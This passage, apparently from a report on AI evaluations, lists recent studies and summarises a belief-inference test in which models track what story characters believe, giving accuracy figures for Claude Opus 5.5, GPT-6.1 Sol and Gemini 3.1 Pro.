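| Igoe and colleagues | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Li and colleagues | November 2026 | Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 |

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test that gives Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 evidence for and against the same hypothesis. Epoch AI has tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own research tasks, but those tasks do not measure the use of evidence separately from other skills.

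*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (October 2026) suggests that recent models still differ on a related test, in which a model reads a story and infers what each character believes from the evidence that character has seen. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about the events 99.0% of the time but about the characters' beliefs only 71.2% of the time. Telling it which evidence each character had seen raised the second figure to 92.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 94.7% to 99.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was above 99% either way. Claude made errors in 35.7% of cases when a character had received no new evidence, but in only 7.6% when the character had. It may sometimes have changed the belief it attributed to a character because of facts that only the reader knew.
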